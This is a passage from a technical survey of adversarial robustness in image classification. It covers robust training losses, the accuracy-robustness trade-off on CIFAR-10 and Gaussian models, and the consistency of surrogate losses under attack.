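The loss penalizes vulnerability on an image only after the network has learned the image's label, and the penalty is capped at log(1/c). Kim and Wang prove that this loss is the sum of a truncated standard loss and a truncated robust loss. It becomes the standard loss at c = 1 and approaches the ordinary robust loss as c falls to 0, so c acts much like a mixing weight.

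A low sensible loss still guarantees robustness within the full ball. If the network misclassifies any point in an image's ball, that image adds at least log(1/c) to the total loss, so robust error is at most the average sensible loss divided by log(1/c). At c = 0.5, the ordinary robust loss gives the same bound.

The algorithm stops when the network becomes unsure, even if a person would see no difference between the two images, so it does not recognise actual changes of class. Kim and Wang concede that such changes do not explain the loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8 brightness levels, where they are not noticeable, and also point to limited network capacity. At that radius, the method works mainly as a weaker attack that avoids training the network on examples it cannot yet handle. Kim and Wang report more than 90% natural accuracy on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy comparable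 to that of other methods. *Robust Alignment* (2026) similarly uses milder perturbations for inputs near the boundary.

### Comparing probabilities at the same point

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, locate the flaw in the probabilities that training asks for. Let p(x) be the true class probabilities at x and q(x) the network's. In terms of the KL divergence, the usual robust loss is the average over x of

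max over x′ of KL(p(x)‖q(x′))

Suppose a photograph has a 95% probability of showing a cat and a slightly blurred copy has 85%, with "dog" as the only alternative. A network that outputs exactly these probabilities is as good as possible, but the usual loss charges it 0.05 for the blurred copy. The true probabilities therefore need not minimise the robust loss. The self-consistent robust error, or SCORE, compares both at the perturbed point instead:

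max over x′ of KL(p(x′)‖q(x′))

A network that matches the true probabilities everywhere has a SCORE of 0. A constant can reach 0 only if the true probabilities are constant throughout the balls around the data. SCORE differs most clearly from the adversarial risk of Suggala and colleagues on the stripes. Under the 0/1 version of SCORE, the Bayes classifier has an error of 0 there, while a constant has an error of 1 because every ball contains points with the other label. This version is close to the definition that Diochnos and colleagues prefer, which uses the true label of x′. It penalises a classifier for missing a real change of class, so it needs no standard loss to exclude constants.

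Unfortunately, SCORE also needs something that nobody has, the true probabilities around each training image. Pang and colleagues tried to estimate how they change with generative models, but the estimates were too noisy. They then replaced the KL divergence with a distance D that obeys the triangle inequality, which gives

|M − C| ≤ SCORE ≤ M + C

Here M is the usual robust loss measured with D, and C is the average over x of the largest distance between p(x) and p(x′) within the ball. C depends only on the data, so lowering M lowers the upper bound, but once M falls below C, lowering it further raises the lower bound. In a one-dimensional example where C was about 0.12, SCORE fell early in training and began to rise when M reached about that value. Pang and colleagues offer this as an explanation of why long adversarial training can overfit.

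The bound cannot fix training where a constant minimises the usual loss. On the stripes, if D is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of class probabilities, then C = 1. A constant has M = 1/2, the lowest possible value, and a SCORE of 1, while the Bayes classifier has M = 1 and a SCORE of 0. Training on M therefore still selects the constant, despite its higher SCORE. For their evaluation, Pang and colleagues assume that the most likely label never changes within the ball. This amounts to the margin condition, under which a Bayes classifier already minimises the usual robust error.

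In practice, their method keeps PGD training or TRADES and replaces the KL divergence with the squared error, the sum of squared differences between probabilities. True distances performed poorly in their tests, so they extended the theory to convex functions of a distance. The table shows results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, averaged over five runs. The squared-error versions also cap the loss during training.

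| Training | Natural accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, KL divergence | 82.5% | 48.4% |
| PGD, squared error | 82.8% | 49.6% |
| TRADES, KL divergence | 81.5% | 49.1% |
| TRADES, squared error | 83.8% | 49.6% |

The gains are modest, but the change requires no extra computation. With a larger network and a million generated images, Pang and colleagues reached 88.1% natural and 61.5% robust accuracy at a weight of β = 4, compared with 86.0% and 60.7% for the earlier method they modified. The choice of weight also matters. In a separate series of runs with the squared error, lowering β from 6 to 3 raised natural accuracy from 86.6% to 88.6% and left robust accuracy at about 61%. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that a trade-off remains in practice and attribute it to limited training data.

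## Does the data or the training cause the loss of accuracy?

On CIFAR-10, every robust training method described so far gives lower natural accuracy than ordinary training. Researchers disagree about the cause. Some think it is the data. If the most accurate classifier depends on details that an adversary can change, no training method can make it robust, and the weight between a standard and a robust loss sets an unavoidable tradeoff between accuracy and robustness. Others think that a classifier with high natural and robust accuracy exists but that training fails to find it. In that case the weight only compensates for this failure, and better training or more data should make it unnecessary.

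### One reliable feature and many fragile ones

The best-known argument that data can force a trade-off comes from Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. They constructed a distribution with two equally common labels, +1 and −1. The first feature of an input equals its label y with probability p, and −y otherwise. Each of the other d features is normally distributed with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is so small that any one of these features alone is almost useless for predicting y.

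Together, the weak features predict the label more accurately than the first feature does. Their average has mean ηy and standard deviation 1/√d. If η = 3/√d, the mean lies three standard deviations from 0, and the sign of the average matches the label for 99.9% of inputs. With p = 0.95, the first feature matches the label for 95% of inputs.

An adversary that can change every feature by up to ε = 2η can shift the mean of each weak feature from ηy to −ηy, the mean for the other label. With d = 10,000, η is 0.03 and ε is 0.06. The average of the weak features then gives the wrong label for 99.9% of inputs. The first feature is always 1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot reverse its sign.

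Theorem 2.1 extends this to every classifier. Let u be a classifier's error rate on unattacked inputs whose first feature is right, and v its error rate on unattacked inputs whose first feature is wrong. The proof has three steps:

1. The natural error is N = pu + (1 − p)v.
2. After the attack, an input whose first feature is right looks exactly like an unattacked input of the other class whose first feature is wrong. The classifier treats the two alike, so it is right about one whenever it is wrong about the other. Its accuracy on attacked inputs is therefore v if the first feature is right and, by the same argument, u if the first feature is wrong.
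3. The accuracy under this attack is pv + (1 − p)u. Since p is at least 1/2, this is at most p/(1 − p) times the natural error.

As a formula,

robust accuracy ≤ pv + (1 − p)u ≤ p/(1 − p) × N

A classifier with natural accuracy of at least 1 − δ therefore has robust accuracy of at most pδ/(1 − p), which is 19δ at p = 0.95. If its natural accuracy is 99%, its robust accuracy is at most 19%, and if its natural accuracy is 96%, its robust accuracy is at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the first feature has 95% natural accuracy and 95% robust accuracy, which meets the bound exactly.

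The theorem also shows how the weight β on boundary error affects which classifier minimises N + βB under the 0/1 loss. Since R = N + B, the theorem implies B ≥ 1 − N/(1 − p). The weak features give the lower value of N + βB when β is below about 1 − p, or 0.05, and the first feature gives the lowest value above that. Minimising the robust loss alone (β = 1) therefore selects the first feature, which lowers natural accuracy by about five points, rather than a constant classifier, which has only 50% accuracy. A constant classifier minimises robust error only when ε is at least 1, because the adversary can then set the first feature to 0 for both classes.

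### Unequal classes

A trade-off can also arise simply because one class is rarer than the other. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) studies two classes that follow normal distributions with means μ and −μ and a variance of 1 in every direction. A share π of the inputs has label +1, and the adversary can move an input by up to ε in the ℓ2 norm (straight-line distance).

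Against a linear classifier, the adversary does best to push every input straight towards the decision boundary. This has the same effect as moving both means closer to 0 by ε, so the most robust linear classifier is the Bayes classifier for the shifted means. Dobriban and colleagues prove that no other classifier does better, however complex it is and however much data it learns from. Measured along the line through the two means, the best classifier answers +1 above the threshold

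q / (2(‖μ‖ − ε)), where q = ln((1 − π)/π)

If the classes are equally common, q is 0 and the threshold stays at 0 for every ε below ‖μ‖, so there is no trade-off, as in Frank's one-dimensional example. If +1 is the rarer class, the threshold rises with ε and the classifier correctly classifies fewer inputs from that class. The table gives values from the formula for ‖μ‖ = 1 and π = 0.2.

| ε | Best threshold | Rare class recognised, without attack | Natural error | Robust error |
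|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 62% | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| 0.5 | 1.39 | 35% | 13.7% | 18.6% |
| 0.7 | 2.31 | 9.5% | 18.1% | 19.9% |
| 0.8 | 3.47 | 0.7% | 19.9% | 20.0% |

A constant classifier that always predicts the common class has an error of 20% in both columns. It becomes optimal at ε = ‖μ‖ = 1, as it does when the classes are equally common, but the best classifier is already almost constant at ε = 0.8. At ε = 0.5, the Bayes classifier has a robust error of 20.8%, slightly higher than the constant classifier's 20%.

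When three classes lie along a line, the most robust classifier may never predict the middle one. Dobriban and colleagues consider classifiers that assign a band between two thresholds to the middle class. If the band is narrower than 2ε, the adversary can push every input out of it, so the classifier gets no middle-class input right under attack, and the band makes the outer classes easier to attack. The best band is therefore either wider than 2ε or absent, and a slight change in the class proportions can eliminate it. In one example, the middle class has 30% of the data and the outer classes have 35% each. A classifier that never predicts the middle class still has a lower robust error there than the Bayes classifier.

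When the classes are equally common, the trade-off is absent only in special cases. In the ℓ∞ norm, the most robust linear classifier subtracts ε from the size of each coordinate of μ and ignores coordinates smaller than ε. Suppose one coordinate of μ is 1, a hundred others are 0.2, and ε is 0.3. The Bayes classifier uses all of them and has a natural error of 1.3% and a robust error of 72%. The most robust linear classifier uses only the first and has a natural error of 16% and a robust error of 24%. This is the trade-off that Tsipras and colleagues described, but with a normally distributed first feature. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) derives the best classifier for unequal classes with correlated features, which is also a Bayes classifier for shifted means.

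These results are exact, but normal distributions can be a poor guide to what training does with images. Hayes (2020), in *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data*, trained a linear classifier with a single weight on two classes with means 1 and −1. The best possible accuracy is 84.13%. The classifier's test accuracy was 84.12% when trained with ε = 0 and 84.06% when trained with ε = 20, even though an adversary with ε = 20 can make every input look like the other class.

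This happens because training pushes the weight towards 0, the constant solution, but the weight never settles there. In each step, a positive weight falls on average by an amount proportional to ε − 1, while a negative weight rises by an amount proportional to ε + 1. The weight therefore spends more time above 0 than below it, and any positive weight, however small, gives the most accurate classifier. Hayes did not find this immunity in non-linear networks on CIFAR-10, and warns against generalising from such simple models.

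### Classes that lie far apart

The opposing argument is based on measurements of real images. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) computed the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label. If the smallest such distance exceeds 2ε, no two images with different labels can be turned into the same image by changing each by at most ε. The datasets included Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes, such as "dog" and "bird".

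| Dataset | Usual ε | 2ε | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

For SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, the figures leave out a few images, mostly duplicates with two different labels. All the distances are larger than 2ε, most of them several times larger.

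With such gaps, the perturbation balls of different classes do not overlap, so a perfect classifier exists. Yang and colleagues construct one that chooses the nearest class. They also trained networks on the test images themselves. On CIFAR-10, such a network had 100% natural and 99.99% robust accuracy on those images, so a standard network can represent a suitable classifier. They conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification.

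This conclusion is too strong. For CIFAR-10 with random labels, the same paper reports a smallest distance of 0.125 between training images and 0.098 between test and training images, both well above 0.062. A perfectly robust classifier therefore exists for those images and labels too, but nobody could learn to predict the random test labels from the training images. Separation shows that a solution exists for a fixed set of images, but not that the training images contain enough information to find it.

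Finding that a sample is separated does not even rule out the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues. Yang and colleagues point out that the classes in this distribution overlap, because normal distributions have no outer limit, whereas image classes seem not to overlap. But a finite sample from the distribution would still look separated. With d = 10,000, it is almost certain that every two inputs in a sample of 50,000 differ by more than 4 in at least one feature. The adversary needs only ε = 0.06, so the sample would pass the separation test by a wide margin even though the theorem guarantees a trade-off.

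### Training images and new images

Yang and colleagues also measured how well robust training generalises to new images. On CIFAR-10, a network trained on the robust loss alone had 99.8% natural and 93.5% robust accuracy on the training images, but only 83.5% and 43.5% on the test images. The network had enough capacity and the optimisation worked, but what it learned did not generalise. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also argues that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise.

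Dropout, which switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting, helped in some cases. On SVHN, it raised the natural accuracy of TRADES (β = 3) from 91.9% to 94.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. On CIFAR-10, it raised the natural accuracy of PGD training from 83.5% to 85.2% but slightly lowered its robust accuracy.

The same experiments also combine a standard and a robust loss, which shows what weighting the two losses can achieve on real images. Each row of CIFAR-10 results below comes from one run, with ε = 0.031 and a 10-step PGD attack.

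| Training loss | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard loss alone (α = 0) | 93.8% | 0.0% |
| Mixture, α = 1/3 | 85.1% | 39.6% |
| Mixture, α = 1/2 | 84.6% | 40.9% |
| Mixture, α = 2/3 | 83.9% | 41.8% |
| Robust loss alone (α = 1) | 83.5% | 43.5% |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 85.6% | 46.6% |
| TRADES, β = 3, with dropout | 86.4% | 49.0% |

Each increase in α lowers natural accuracy and raises robust accuracy. The data cannot be forcing this tradeoff, because TRADES does better on both measures than any of the mixtures that include a robust loss, and adding dropout improves both further. Tsipras and colleagues saw the same tradeoff when they trained on batches of half clean and half perturbed images. At ε = 8/255, these batches gave 84.7% natural and 37.6% robust accuracy, compared with 79.6% and 41.9% for perturbed images alone.

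Poor generalisation is consistent with both explanations, because a large network could also memorise a sample from the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues and fail on new inputs. Larger datasets could distinguish them, since the trade-off should shrink with more examples if a shortage of data causes it, but will remain if the distribution itself forces it.

### A trade-off from too little data

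Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, prove that a shortage of data can create a trade-off even when a perfect solution exists. They study noiseless linear regression, where the model predicts a number by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results. The true weights make no errors on natural or perturbed inputs. When many sets of weights fit the training data exactly, training picks the set with the smallest sum of squared weights.

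The simplest example has three features. The true weights are (1, 0, 1), and the adversary can add (1, 1, −1) to any input or subtract it. Neither change affects the correct answer, because 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. The only training input is (0, 0, 1), whose target is 1. Ordinary training picks the weights (0, 0, 1).

Adversarial training also uses the perturbed copy (1, 1, 0), which has the same target. The first two weights must now add up to 1, and the smallest solution is (½, ½, 1). This improves the first weight but makes the second one worse. If the second feature varies much more than the first, the change in its weight adds more to the prediction error than the change in the first weight removes. The table gives mean squared errors for independent, normally distributed features with mean 0 and variances of 1 for the first and 10 for the second.

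| Training | Weights | Natural error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (0, 0, 1) | 1.00 | 3.60 |
| Adversarial | (½, ½, 1) | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| Robust self-training | (10/11, 1/11, 1) | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Adversarial training lowers the robust error but raises the natural error, even though the extra training input is correct. The trade-off would disappear with enough labelled inputs to determine all three weights.

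Robust self-training instead uses unlabelled inputs to remove the loss of accuracy. An ordinary model first learns from the labelled data and assigns labels to the unlabelled inputs. A second model then learns from both sets, using a standard and a robust loss. In the linear case, the second model must fit the labelled data exactly and give the same answer for all perturbations of an input. Within these constraints, its predictions on the unlabelled inputs stay as close as possible to the first model's. Those inputs show that the second feature varies more, so the second model keeps that feature's weight small.

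Raghunathan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited unlabelled data, the second model never has a higher natural error than the first and that its robust error equals its natural error. The proof applies only to noiseless linear regression, but it shows that a standard loss can be useful even when there is no trade-off to balance. Here the standard loss transfers information from the first model that the labelled data and the robust loss do not supply.

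### What more data achieves on CIFAR-10

Raghunathan and colleagues tested robust self-training on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 extra unlabelled images. They used the same type of network throughout and measured robust accuracy with a 20-step PGD attack at ε = 8/255.

| Training | Extra images | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | no | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| PGD training | no | 87.3% | 45.8% |
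| TRADES | no | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary self-training | yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training with PGD training | yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Robust self-training with TRADES | yes | 89.7% | 63.1% |

With PGD training, the extra images add 4.5 points of natural accuracy and 12.7 points of robust accuracy. Much of the loss of natural accuracy on CIFAR-10 was therefore not inherent to the data. The right baseline for robust self-training is ordinary self-training, which uses the same images and reaches 96.4% natural accuracy. The gap between them is 4.6 points, compared with 7.9 points between robust and standard training without the extra images.

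The standard loss on the extra images matters too. A method that used those images only to penalise changes in the prediction reached 56.5% robust accuracy, but its natural accuracy was 83.2%, lower than that of PGD training without extra images.

The loss of accuracy also depends on the number of labelled images. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in natural error between adversarial and ordinary training on CIFAR-10 narrows as the training set grows, and they suggest that it would vanish with infinite data. Tsipras and colleagues found, most clearly on MNIST, that adversarial training improved natural accuracy when there were few training images but began to reduce it when there were more. On MNIST, the perturbations act as useful extra data when real images are scarce, and this benefit fades once there are enough of them. Neither experiment shows how large the gap would be with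 unlimited data.

*Robust Alignment* offers some theoretical support for the data-shortage explanation. For two equally common, normally distributed classes in d dimensions, it argues that a number of unlabelled inputs proportional to √d can close the gap between standard and robust generalisation.

### The limits of scale

If the problem were only a lack of data and computation, much larger training runs should solve it. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimates how large they would have to be by fitting scaling laws, formulas that predict a network's robust accuracy from its size, its training data and the quality of the generative model that produces extra images. The researchers used these formulas to train a network that beat the previous best accuracy under AutoAttack by three points. A second network matched the earlier level of robustness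 with 20% less computation.

Even with unlimited CIFAR-10 data, the study estimates that matching human robustness would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. This estimate extrapolates far beyond any actual training run and assumes the methods of 2024, so a better method could make it obsolete. Still, it suggests that more data and computation will not close the gap soon without better training methods.

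The study also found that people classified only about 90% of the attacked images correctly, because the original label no longer suited the other 10%. The human test was small, but it suggests that the data limit robust accuracy to about 90%, whatever the training method. This qualifies the separation argument, because although the nearest CIFAR-10 images with different labels are 0.212 apart, changes of about 0.031 can spoil an image so badly that people no longer see the labelled object. The distance between images in the dataset can therefore be much larger than the change an adversary needs to remove the evidence for the correct class.

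Networks are still well below that limit. The study's most robust network reached about 74% accuracy under AutoAttack, up from a previous best of about 71%. Ambiguous images do not explain the remaining gap of about 16 points.

Researchers in 2026 still treat the trade-off as unsolved. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, looked for its cause in the way training changes a network's parameters. They used PGD training to adapt a network already trained on ImageNet to CIFAR-10. Just 5% of the parameters received 67.7% of the total gradient. Setting these parameters to zero reduced robust accuracy from 43.6% to 3.7%, while zeroing a random 5% reduced it only to 39.5%.

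Wang and colleagues therefore update only the parameters with the largest gradients. Their method achieved 3.0 points higher natural accuracy and 2.8 points higher robust accuracy than LoRA, a common method that trains small added matrices instead of the original parameters. Both methods used the same data, so at least that part of the loss came from training. However, zeroing the selected parameters also cut natural accuracy from 85.0% to 29.8%, so they matter for much more than robustness. The network they examined had 85.0% natural and 43.6% robust accuracy, well below what robust self-training achieved in 2020 with extra images.

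## Do trainable losses have the same minimisers as the 0/1 loss?

Even with unlimited data, the choice of training loss could reduce accuracy. Most proofs that a constant classifier minimises an adversarial loss concern the 0/1 loss, but networks minimise a surrogate such as cross-entropy. A surrogate can rank classifiers differently from the 0/1 loss, so a constant classifier can become optimal at a different weighting of the standard and adversarial losses.

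### An example with two inputs

Suppose there are only two inputs, +1 and −1, which are equally common and labelled by their signs. A linear model gives input x the score wx + b, and the adversary can move an input by up to ε = 1.2. The margin of an input is its label times its score, so a positive margin means a correct prediction. The logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes, is log(1 + exp(−margin)).

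Changing b to −b leaves the average loss unchanged, and the loss is convex, so b = 0 is optimal. For positive w, both inputs then have a margin of w, which the adversary can lower by 1.2w to −0.2w. With mixing weight α, training minimises

(1 − α) log(1 + exp(−w)) + α log(1 + exp(0.2w))

At α = 1, only the second term remains, and it is lowest at w = 0. The trained model therefore gives every input a score of 0, which means a probability of 1/2 for each label. The classifier is constant and undecided, as Liu and colleagues' theorem on linear models would suggest.

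Adding a standard loss can make the best w positive. Close to w = 0, the standard term falls at a rate of (1 − α)/2 and the adversarial term rises at a rate of 0.2α/2. The best w is therefore positive exactly when 1 − α > 0.2α, or α < 1/1.2, which is about 0.83. For any ε above 1, the condition is α < 1/ε. The best w is about 2.0 at α = 0.5 and 1.1 at α = 0.7. Any positive w gives a classifier with 100% natural and 0% robust accuracy, because the adversary can push both inputs across 0.

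Under the 0/1 loss, a classifier with positive w and b = 0 has a weighted error of α, and a constant has 1/2. If b must be 0, the constant is better when α exceeds 1/2. For α between 0.5 and 0.83, the logistic loss is lower for the classifier with positive w, which has no robust accuracy, while the 0/1 loss is lower for the constant, which has 50% natural and 50% robust accuracy. The losses differ because the 0/1 loss counts a full error whenever the adversary moves an input across the boundary, while the logistic loss depends on how far past the boundary the input goes, which here is only 0.2.

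With a larger ε, the disagreement can reverse. At ε = 3, the logistic loss favours the constant classifier from α = 1/3, but the 0/1 loss favours it only from α = 1/2.

At ε = 1.2, the 0/1 loss has an even better solution if b can vary. A classifier that switches labels at 0.6 classifies both inputs correctly, and it still classifies −1 correctly under attack because the adversary can move that input only as far as 0.2. The table compares the three classifiers at α = 0.6, using the best w for each of the two non-constant ones.

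| Classifier | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy | 0/1 mixture | Logistic mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, score 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| Switches at 0 | 100% | 0% | 0.60 | 0.593 |
| Switches at 0.6 | 100% | 50% | 0.30 | 0.641 |

The classifier with the lowest logistic loss has the highest 0/1 loss. Under attack, the classifier that switches at 0 has two margins of −0.2w, and the one that switches at 0.6 has margins of −0.8w and 0.4w. Both pairs average −0.2w, and a convex loss, such as the logistic loss, is never higher for two equal margins than for two unequal ones with the same average. But the equal margins give two errors, and the unequal ones give only one. When b is free, the 0/1 loss is lower for the classifier with unequal margins at every α below 1, while the logistic loss is never lower for it.

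### Consistency and calibration

At α = 1, the exact minimiser w = 0 has a robust error of 1/2, but training only approaches it. For every positive w, the robust error is 1, even though the worst-case logistic loss gets arbitrarily close to its minimum as w shrinks. At w = 0.1, for example, the loss is 0.703, just above the minimum of 0.693.

A surrogate loss is consistent if every sequence of scoring functions that drives the worst-case surrogate loss to its minimum also drives the robust error to its minimum. Unless stated otherwise, this must hold for every data distribution, and the scoring functions can be any functions, not just linear models or networks of some fixed size.

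Without an adversary, consistency is easy to achieve. A convex loss is consistent exactly when it has a negative slope at a margin of 0, as the logistic and hinge losses do. *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) shows that, if the model class is rich enough, the excess error is at most the square root of twice the excess cross-entropy. A cross-entropy within 0.0002 of its minimum therefore guarantees an error within 2 percentage points of its minimum.

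Calibration is the consistency requirement applied only to data concentrated at a single input, which can have either label. Without an adversary, calibration and consistency are equivalent for the usual continuous losses, because one can choose the best score for each input separately. With an adversary, the loss at an input depends on the scores throughout its ball, and the balls of different inputs overlap. In *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification*, Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022) point out that calibration is still necessary for consistency but may no longer be sufficient.

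### Why convex losses fail

Meunier and colleagues proved that no convex loss is calibrated against an adversary, so none is consistent. *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2023) adapts their argument into a short counterexample. Both classes have the same uniform distribution over a ball of diameter ε, so the two labels are equally likely at every input, and the adversary can move any input to any other.

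No classifier can have a robust error below 1/2, and a constant classifier achieves 1/2. For a convex loss φ, the average of φ(u) and φ(−u) is at least φ(0), so the lowest possible surrogate loss is φ(0). A classifier that gives every input a score of 0 achieves this minimum.

Now suppose the centre of the ball has a score of 1/n and every other point has a score of −1/n. The adversary can move an input with label +1 to a point with a negative score, and one with label −1 to the centre. Every input then has a margin of −1/n, so the worst-case loss is φ(−1/n). For the logistic loss, this is 0.744 at n = 10 and 0.698 at n = 100, and it approaches the minimum of 0.693 as n grows. The robust error is 1 for every n, twice that of a constant classifier.

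The result depends on how one treats a score of exactly 0. The usual convention assigns it the label +1, which is correct for half of the inputs here. Some earlier papers counted a score of 0 as wrong for both labels. Meunier and colleagues show that convex losses then fail even without an adversary. Take a single input with two equally likely labels. A score of 0 minimises the convex loss but has an error of 1 under that definition, while any other score has an error of 1/2. Meunier and colleagues attribute some of the contradictions between published results to small differences in definition like this one.

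### Losses that are consistent

Frank and Niles-Weed also found exactly which losses are consistent. For a continuous, non-increasing loss that approaches 0 for large margins, the condition is

lowest value of ½φ(u) + ½φ(−u) < φ(0)

When both labels are equally likely, a score of 0 must therefore have a higher expected loss than some other score. This rules out the counterexample, because scores that shrink towards 0 no longer approach the minimum.

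| Loss for margin u | φ(0) | Lowest average | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, log(1 + exp(−u)) | 0.69 | 0.69 | no |
| Hinge, max(1 − u, 0) | 1 | 1 | no |
| Sigmoid, 1/(1 + exp(u)) | 0.5 | 0.5 | no |
| Shifted sigmoid, 1/(1 + exp(u − 1)) | 0.73 | 0.5 | yes |
| ρ-margin, min(1, max(1 − u/ρ, 0)) | 1 | 0.5 | yes |

The sigmoid loss is non-convex but still not consistent in the adversarial setting. Meunier and colleagues proved that shifted versions of such losses are calibrated and conjectured that they are also consistent. Frank and Niles-Weed later confirmed the conjecture.

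The ρ-margin loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and falls linearly to 0 as the margin rises from 0 to ρ. Frank and Niles-Weed prove that the worst-case ρ-margin loss is always at least as far above its minimum as the robust error is above its own. So if the loss is within 0.01 of its minimum, the robust error is within 1 percentage point of its minimum.

However, the ρ-margin loss is flat for negative margins and for margins above ρ, so gradient methods can get stuck on it, as they can on the 0/1 loss. In the two-input example with ρ = 1 and α = 0.6, the lopsided classifier with w = 2.5 and b = −1.5 minimises the ρ-margin mixture, at 0.30. But if training starts at the logistic solution, with w = 1.56 and b = 0, the margins are 1.56 without an attack and −0.31 under attack, both on flat parts of the loss. The gradient is 0, so training stays at this solution, where the loss is 0.60. Consistency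 therefore guarantees a good classifier only if training gets close to the minimum.

### When convex losses are safe

A loss that fails on one distribution may still work on others. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) shows when this happens, assuming the inputs follow a probability density. A convex loss that is consistent without an adversary stays consistent with one if and only if the classifier with the lowest robust error is unique "up to degeneracy".

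This kind of uniqueness allows differences that do not affect robust error. Two minimisers of robust error count as the same if every classifier that matches them wherever they agree is also a minimiser.

For two equally common bell curves of the same width, the optimal classifier is unique only when the radius is less than half the distance between the means. Convex losses are therefore safe only below the radius at which constant classifiers become optimal. If the curves have the same mean but different widths, the optimal classifier is unique at every radius. Frank also cites a distribution for which it is not unique at any positive radius, so a small radius does not always make convex losses safe.

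When the classes are equally common and a constant classifier minimises robust error, the theorem implies that no convex loss is consistent. "Always +1" and "always −1" both have a robust error of 1/2, so if one is optimal, the other is too. They disagree at every point, so uniqueness would require every classifier to be optimal. But a classifier that alternates between the labels in stripes narrower than ε has a robust error of 1. Convex losses are therefore not consistent on the striped distribution of Zhang and colleagues either.

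Convex losses are consistent when some classifier has a robust error of 0, for example when the classes lie more than 2ε apart. Yang and colleagues' measurements suggest that this may hold for CIFAR-10, but they measured a finite set of images, and the consistency theorems cover only two classes. If it does hold, inconsistency cannot explain why cross-entropy training loses accuracy on CIFAR-10.

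Consistency also gives no guarantee about natural error. Classifiers with the same minimal robust error can differ in natural accuracy, as in Frank's rare-class example, and minimising the robust loss does not necessarily yield the more accurate one. Frank suggests that choosing carefully among them could reduce the trade-off.

### How close is close enough?

Consistency describes what happens as the surrogate loss approaches its minimum, but training stops before reaching that limit. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) bounds the excess robust error in terms of the excess surrogate loss, including for convex losses. The bound depends on the data distribution after the best possible attack.

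Suppose that, after this attack, the more likely label at each point always has a probability of at least ½ + a. Then

excess robust error ≤ 2.62 × excess loss / (φ(0) − C)

where C is the lowest expected loss at a point whose labels have probabilities ½ + a and ½ − a. In one of Frank's examples, the inputs fill two separate intervals, the more likely label in each has a probability of 75%, and the gap is at least 2ε wide. The best attack leaves the inputs where they are, so a = 1/4. For the logistic loss, φ(0) is 0.693 and C is 0.562, so the factor is about 20. A loss within 0.001 of its minimum guarantees a robust error within 2 percentage points of its minimum.

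If the more likely label had a probability of only 55%, the factor would be about 520, and the same loss would give no useful guarantee. An attack can also make labels more ambiguous than in the original data. For two bell curves of equal width, the best attack moves the means towards each other. Both labels are then almost equally likely for some inputs, so this bound does not apply. A weaker bound does, but it deteriorates as ε approaches half the distance between the means and fails at that radius. Frank describes the shared-distribution counterexample as atypical, but the guarantees can become very weak before consistency fails.

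### Linear models

These theorems allow any scoring function. *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (Bao, Scott and Sugiyama, 2020) studies linear models whose weight vector has length 1. The size of the score is then the distance to the boundary, and a prediction is robustly correct exactly when its margin exceeds ε. The paper proves that no convex loss is calibrated for these models. When the two labels are equally likely, the expected value of a convex loss is lowest at a score of 0, where the adversary can easily change the prediction.

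Convex losses can be calibrated when there is less label noise. The hinge loss is calibrated if the more likely label's probability always exceeds 1/2 by at least some fixed amount, however small. The logistic loss needs a larger gap. If the more likely label has probability p, the margin that minimises the expected logistic loss is log(p/(1 − p)), which exceeds ε = 0.1 only when p is above 52.5%.

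Bao and colleagues claimed that calibration implies consistency, then withdrew the claim in a 2021 correction. *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (2021) proves that the implication holds for a restricted class of models under two conditions. The lowest robust error in the class must be 0, and some model in the class must almost attain the lowest surrogate loss of any scoring function.

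Bao and colleagues also trained linear models to distinguish the digit 0 from each other digit at ε = 0.1. Robust error was between 26% and 32% with the logistic loss and between 7% and 23% with the hinge loss, although neither loss is calibrated in general. The shifted sigmoid, which is calibrated, did worse than the hinge loss on seven of the nine pairs.

A shifted ramp loss, similar to the ρ-margin loss, did best overall. The experiment used a shift of 0.5, but under the corrected theory this loss is calibrated at ε = 0.1 only for shifts between 0.9 and 1.1. The best-performing loss was therefore not calibrated, so calibration did not predict well which loss would work best.

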